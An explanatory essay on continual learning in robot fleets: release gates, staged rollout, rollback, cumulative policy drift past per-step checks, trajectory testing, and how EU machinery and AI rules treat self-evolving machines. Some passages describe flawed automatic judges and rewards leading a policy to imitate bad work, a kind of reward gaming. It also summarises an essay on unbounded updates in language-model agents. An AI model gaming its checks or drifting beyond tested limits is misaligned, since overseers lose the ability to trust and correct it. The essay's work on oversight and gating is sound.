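The two test robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* were the same model as the training robots and did the same tasks. The test is still useful because cameras and joints differ slightly from one machine to the next, and performance can differ widely. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs. But the tests don't show whether practice at packing phones helps with packing anything else.

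*SOP* comes a little closer to testing this. Its grocery evaluation used 40 objects, and the robots typically practised with about 70% of them during the online training. None was completely new, though, because all 40 came from the set used in earlier training. *Learning while Deploying* varied objects, shelf layouts and instructions within its eight tasks. The policy kept its high grocery scores while learning the long tasks, which is encouraging for a robot with several jobs, but it was practising all eight tasks at once. *SOP* leaves open whether a policy can keep acquiring new skills over time without losing old ones.

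Supervised updates can also make a policy worse. After HG-DAgger training on a single robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63% to 2%, perhaps because the policy had overfit to one robot and one operator. The tests were on other robots, so the policy may have done better on the robot it was trained on. With fleet learning without corrections, success at charging a phone fell from 60% to 40% with two robots but rose to 90% with four. A firm with a couple of robots would need to test each update carefully or pool its data with other firms.

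### What happens when nobody is there?

All 96 robots stopped collecting data from noon until one o'clock because their operators were at lunch and nobody could label attempts or reset scenes.

A working station doesn't have to stop in this way. A packing robot can keep using its last policy overnight while it records what happens. People can label the recordings in the morning and give the robot new weights before the next night shift. This works as long as the old policy is good enough to get through the night and the robot can set aside items it can't handle. SOP reports that laundry folding and box assembly ran continuously for more than 36 hours without getting worse, but this doesn't show how the robots would handle months of wear or a sudden change of product.

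Human-supervised updates would be harder at a remote site with a poor connection. The data from one phone-packing attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so uploading them all requires roughly 53 megabits a second per robot. The 96 robots also relied on cloud servers for every movement, so they needed a connection even when they weren't learning. Designers could run the policy on the robot and upload only failures, but this method also requires successful attempts for the policy to imitate.

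In a home, the owner could supply some of the labels, perhaps by telling the robot that it had put the pans in the wrong cupboard. But an owner is unlikely to reset the kitchen 15 times an hour, so the robot would probably have to practice mostly elsewhere and use the owner's comments to choose among things it could already do.

### Repeated decline and repair

How much a robot loses in Behdin and colleagues' sawtooth of decline and repair depends on the interval between updates. Suppose a policy loses d percentage points of success per day, updates come every T days, and each update uses data that is L days old when the robots receive it. The average loss is

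d × (T/2 + L)

If wear lowers the packer's performance by 0.1 points a day, monthly updates with a week's delay leave it 2.2 points lower on average, while nightly updates with a day's delay leave it 0.15 points lower. People can therefore keep the decline from gradual wear very small without letting the robot decide when to learn.

A sudden change is worse, because success drops at once and stays low until the fix arrives. But a robot that updated itself would also need time to gather experience. Even with automatic updates and people to correct it, the single robot in *SOP* took almost three hours to reach 80%. Using more robots shortened the wait because together they gathered experience faster. In a warehouse, people can cover for the robot during that time, but elsewhere there may be nobody available.

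There is good evidence that long gaps between updates hurt performance. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent online updates with offline training for the same number of training steps. The online version went through eight times as many rounds of collecting data and updating the policy, and its success rate was 32.8 percentage points higher on average.

More frequent updates aren't necessarily better, though. In the phone-packing tests with 16 robots, sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps is small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that very frequent changes may leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

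Fleet learning partly answers Behdin and colleagues' other objection, that people can improve a robot only in ways they already understand. Operators need to recognise that a phone box is badly packed, but they don't need to know which movement caused the problem or how to correct it, because the search through successful attempts works that out. The search can only find methods that some robot has already used, so a problem that no robot in the fleet has solved still needs a person or a different kind of exploration.

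The case for supervised updates is therefore fairly strong for a warehouse whose robots share data, but much weaker for a lone robot far from help.

### Which human role will go next?

Some systems already learn without new human corrections. In the final stage of Yu and colleagues' training, robots learn from the outcomes of their own attempts. Their policy also receives recent predictions from a value network, which help it tell whether it is making progress or is stuck. The robots in *Learning while Deploying* never receive such predictions. In Yu and colleagues' system, the predictions come from a copy of the network that stays fixed during each round, and the policy uses them as a record of progress, but they still give a working robot information about expected reward.

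Labelling is likely to be the next human task automated, because it needs only software and a camera. *SOP* suggests learned reward models and automatic success detection as ways to reduce human work, and FIND already uses a general-purpose AI model to judge its practice. Resetting the scene is harder to automate because it needs a robot that can unpack a phone box and put every part back, or retrieve a screw from the floor.

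Automatic labels would remove an important safeguard from a system that imitates its own successes. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of good attempts but also passes 20% of bad ones. With a policy that succeeds 79% of the time, about 5% of the attempts labelled as successes would be failures. Training might tolerate these errors if they were scattered, but if most were boxes with the charging cable missing under a closed lid, the policy could learn to leave out the cable. The system would imitate any failure the judge passed instead of searching for a better method.

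Spot checks would take fairly little human work. If people checked one attempt in 20, the 96-robot run would need about 490 human labels instead of 9,834, though the sample would have to include attempts that the judge had passed.

It has already become rare for a person to approve each update. The SOP fleet, the 16-robot fleet and the 96-robot fleet all send out new weights automatically, and none of the three papers describes anyone approving each version first. Operators supervise the robots' attempts, but software controls when the policy changes.

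## Who decides when a changed policy goes back to the robots?

Developers can make separate choices about how far ahead a reward extends and how often robots receive new weights. The 16 robots in *Learning while Deploying* trained on rewards that stopped at the end of each attempt, which gives a policy little incentive to act for later results. But their central computers published a new policy after every 50 training steps, so a faulty update could reach the robots within a minute. A developer could instead train a packing robot in simulation on its output over a whole month, test the policy for weeks and release a new one once a year. That leaves plenty of time to find faults, but the policy may have learned to act for results a month away.

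### Tests before release

A release gate is a test that a new policy has to pass before working robots receive it. Of the projects described so far, the Siemens project had the clearest gate, with a 70% success threshold for moving on to harder conditions. Physical Intelligence retrains in batches, which also leaves room for a test, while the other fleets receive updates automatically.

A firm could release a changed policy only if it passes a test on held-back robots, although *Learning from Fleet Experience* used such robots only to measure its method. That rule would have stopped the stool-assembly policy whose success rate fell to 2%.

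The size of the test determines which faults it can catch. If a policy makes a serious mistake, such as swinging an item over the edge of the bench, in a fraction p of cartons, the chance of seeing no such mistake in n test cartons is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that makes a serious mistake on 1% of cartons has about a 5% chance of packing 300 without one, so 300 clean cartons are good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. One robot can pack them in under four hours. But a rate of 1% would still mean about six serious mistakes in a 640-carton shift. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cartons, or 375 hours of robot time. A fleet of 100 robots could do that in four hours, but only by running the untested policy on all of them. Gates can therefore catch common faults, but rare and dangerous ones call for protection that doesn't depend on the policy, such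 as a barrier or a limit on force.

Repeated testing also weakens a gate. If a firm submits a new candidate every night and each has the same 1% fault, the chance that at least one of 20 passes by luck is about 63%.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a few robots get the new policy first. This does little to limit the damage from a fault that spoils one carton in ten, because the fault shows up after about the same number of cartons whether five robots pack them or 100. Staging helps much more with faults that take time to appear. If a new grip wears out the gripper's pads in two days, the firm has to replace the pads on five robots instead of 100. The robots that still run the old policy also serve as a comparison. If both groups get worse on the same day, the cause is probably a new product or a change in the lighting.

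Rollback means restoring the policy's previous weights. A monitor that tracks recent success, like the one *ROBOGATE* recommends, could trigger it automatically. But rollback restores only the policy. Any bags the faulty version dropped are still on the floor, and if its recorded attempts are still in the data used to train the next version, engineers have to remove those attempts. They may also need to restore the robot's memory if it lasts between tasks.

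### Can small approved updates add up to a large change?

They can if each version only has to resemble the one before it. Imagine that the packer presses lids with a force of 20 newtons, that every nightly update raises this by 1%, and that the gate accepts any change of up to 2% from the previous night. Every update passes. After 100 nights, the force is

20 × 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54 newtons

which nobody approved. If the gate instead compares each version with the original tested policy and allows a change of 10%, it rejects the tenth update.

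Drift builds up this quickly only when the updates push in a consistent direction. If each of n updates moves a policy by a distance d, the total movement is nd when they all point the same way, but only about √n × d when their directions are random. Over a year of nightly updates, that is 365d in the first case and about 19d in the second. A flaw in a standing reward is worrying because it can push every update the same way.

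Chance variation in the tests can hide drift as well. When engineers test two policies 120 times each and both truly succeed 98% of the time, the measured rates will typically differ by almost two percentage points. A gate with so few tests can easily miss a loss of half a point. Ten such losses would bring success down to 93%, a drop engineers would be much more likely to notice if they compared the latest version with the first.

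*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay about language-model agents, distinguishes bounded from unbounded updates in a similar way. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version developers tested thoroughly before deployment. According to the essay, this is much more dangerous when people can't read what has changed, and changes to network weights are usually harder to read than notes in a text file. Most of what a robot policy learns is in its weights, so a packing firm has good reason to bound its updates.

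One common measure of how far a policy has moved is

distance = average of log [π_new(A | o) / π_ref(A | o)]

where π_ref is the tested reference policy, the observations o come from a fixed set of recorded scenes, and the new policy chooses the movements A. The distance is zero if the two policies behave identically in those scenes. Engineers can penalise it during training or refuse to release a policy that exceeds a limit.

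A policy can stay close to the reference and still behave badly. A flawed judge can make a particular mistake more common, as with the wrong-drawer failures. A distance limit also misses any change that appears only in scenes outside the recorded set.

### Who chooses the training data?

Before release, developers can choose what a system trains on and remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that they lose much of this control once a system learns on the job, because its training data then comes from the work itself. It compares this to how people who are paid for billable hours become less honest about how they spend their time.

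A packing robot could run into the same problem just before Christmas, when managers want speed and customers won't return damaged goods until January. Nightly training in December would count many damaged items as successes. Reviewing every episode by hand, as the Siemens engineers did, would be much harder for a large fleet.

The essay is about agents that can reason about their own goals, so much of its concern doesn't apply to packing arms. But it also predicts that companies may keep agents with unbounded updates mostly in-house and release snapshots as fast as they can test them. A robot firm could do something similar by letting one copy of its policy learn continuously on a central computer while the working robots use the last snapshot that passed testing.

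### Testing where a policy is heading

A snapshot test shows how a policy behaves today, but not how it will behave after another month of learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), propose testing the whole path a system's behaviour may take as it learns. Their method has three parts:

1. Evaluators run copies of the system through long, controlled sequences of experience.
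2. At regular intervals, they pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do.
3. They use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will behave after the experience it is about to have.

Engineers could give one copy of the packer a simulated year of heavy boxes and another a year of floppy bags, and test both every simulated month. If the second copy pressed too hard by the simulated June, they would know before a real arm learned to do the same.

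The proposal comes without experiments, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could defeat it. The first is that small differences between policies may grow. If every update multiplied the difference between two policies by 1.1, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates, and we could learn little about any particular robot from a sandbox. With a multiplier of 0.9, the difference would practically vanish. The second obstacle is that learning may settle into several different patterns of behaviour, some of which the sandbox never reaches. Good runs therefore can't rule out a dangerous pattern, however many there are, though a single bad run is enough to show that one exists.

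They therefore suggest choosing learning rules that shrink differences, limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when it becomes hard to predict. They expect curiosity rewards to make a system more sensitive to small differences, which is another reason to turn those rewards off in a warehouse.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that when a system learns well-defined tasks one after another, people can test it thoroughly after each learning step. They think this is impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. A packing fleet with one shared policy is close to the first case. If household robots learned separately in 10,000 homes, their maker would have 10,000 policies to test after every round of updates.

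Their definition of continual learning also includes systems that adapt through recent context or stored notes while their weights stay fixed. A gate that checks only new weights would miss these changes. A robot with a lasting memory could behave differently in March than in January without anyone releasing an update.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and sets rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise from the way it is intended to evolve. The machine's control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

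The regulation also prohibits the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and it explicitly includes changes made during the learning phase. This covers cumulative drift better than a limit on each step would. If 54 newtons is enough to injure a hand, a change that leads the arm to apply that force is unlawful even if the arm learned it gradually.

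Some of the requirements are similar to keeping a release log. A machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any changes to its software. The log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. These records would help investigators determine which version was running during an accident.

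Outside approval is compulsory only for certain parts. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. This would cover a network that stops the arm when it detects a person, if the network counts as self-evolving, but probably not a policy that only chooses how to pack a carton. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads "self-evolving" as including models that stopped learning before they were sold, because training has already given them complex behaviour that is hard to predict. On that reading, freezing the person detector wouldn't exempt it. However, Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad interpretation, and the regulation's wording allows a narrower one.

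An update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection. Planned nightly updates therefore usually wouldn't count. If they drifted beyond the manufacturer's plan, it would be harder to identify which night's update was the modification, and the definition doesn't specify whether to judge updates individually or together.

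Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. A robot fleet can create one of these loops by imitating attempts that its judge wrongly passed, such as packing a phone box without its charging cable.

The other rule, on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. According to a summary by The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, changes to a continuously learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A manufacturer can thus get a range of future changes approved at that assessment.

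Neither article now applies directly to robots as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products subject to the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section that contains Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should apply to robots in some form. Article 43 isn't among the provisions they must reflect, although the Machinery Regulation already treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

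For an ordinary packing policy, these rules seem to let the manufacturer decide on most individual updates. It has to set the limits in advance and stay within them, but it can let software release each version.

### Is a frozen policy safer?

When a policy is frozen, engineers know that the robots are running the version they tested. They can reproduce a failure, and they don't have to work out which of several recent versions caused it.

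However, a test result applies only to the conditions in which the policy was tested. A packer that was safe with one-kilogram boxes may swing a six-kilogram jar too fast, and an arm with loose joints may overshoot a point where it used to stop. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent either problem. But worse performance, like that of the frozen policies on the rusting pendulum, isn't always dangerous. Leaving a lid open is only a nuisance compared with dropping a jar, which can break someone's foot.

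This is a good argument for retesting frozen policies, for example whenever a heavier product arrives or a joint reaches a certain amount of wear, but a weaker one for letting policies learn without a gate. An ungated learner faces the same changes in its surroundings, and its own behaviour changes too, so its test results become outdated for two reasons.

A gate does delay repairs. In the earlier example of gradual wear, testing each nightly update for another week would raise the average drop in the packer's success rate from 0.15 to 0.85 percentage points. Many warehouses could accept that. The firm can't leave a newly discovered danger unaddressed for a week, but it can slow the arm down, take the product off the line or stop the robot while people test a fix.

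Stopping is not always safe, though. A care robot helping someone out of the bath can't let go or freeze when the person slips in a way its training never covered. It must respond within a fraction of a second, too soon for new weights to arrive under any release policy. Its makers would have to test beforehand how it adapts with the weights it already has.
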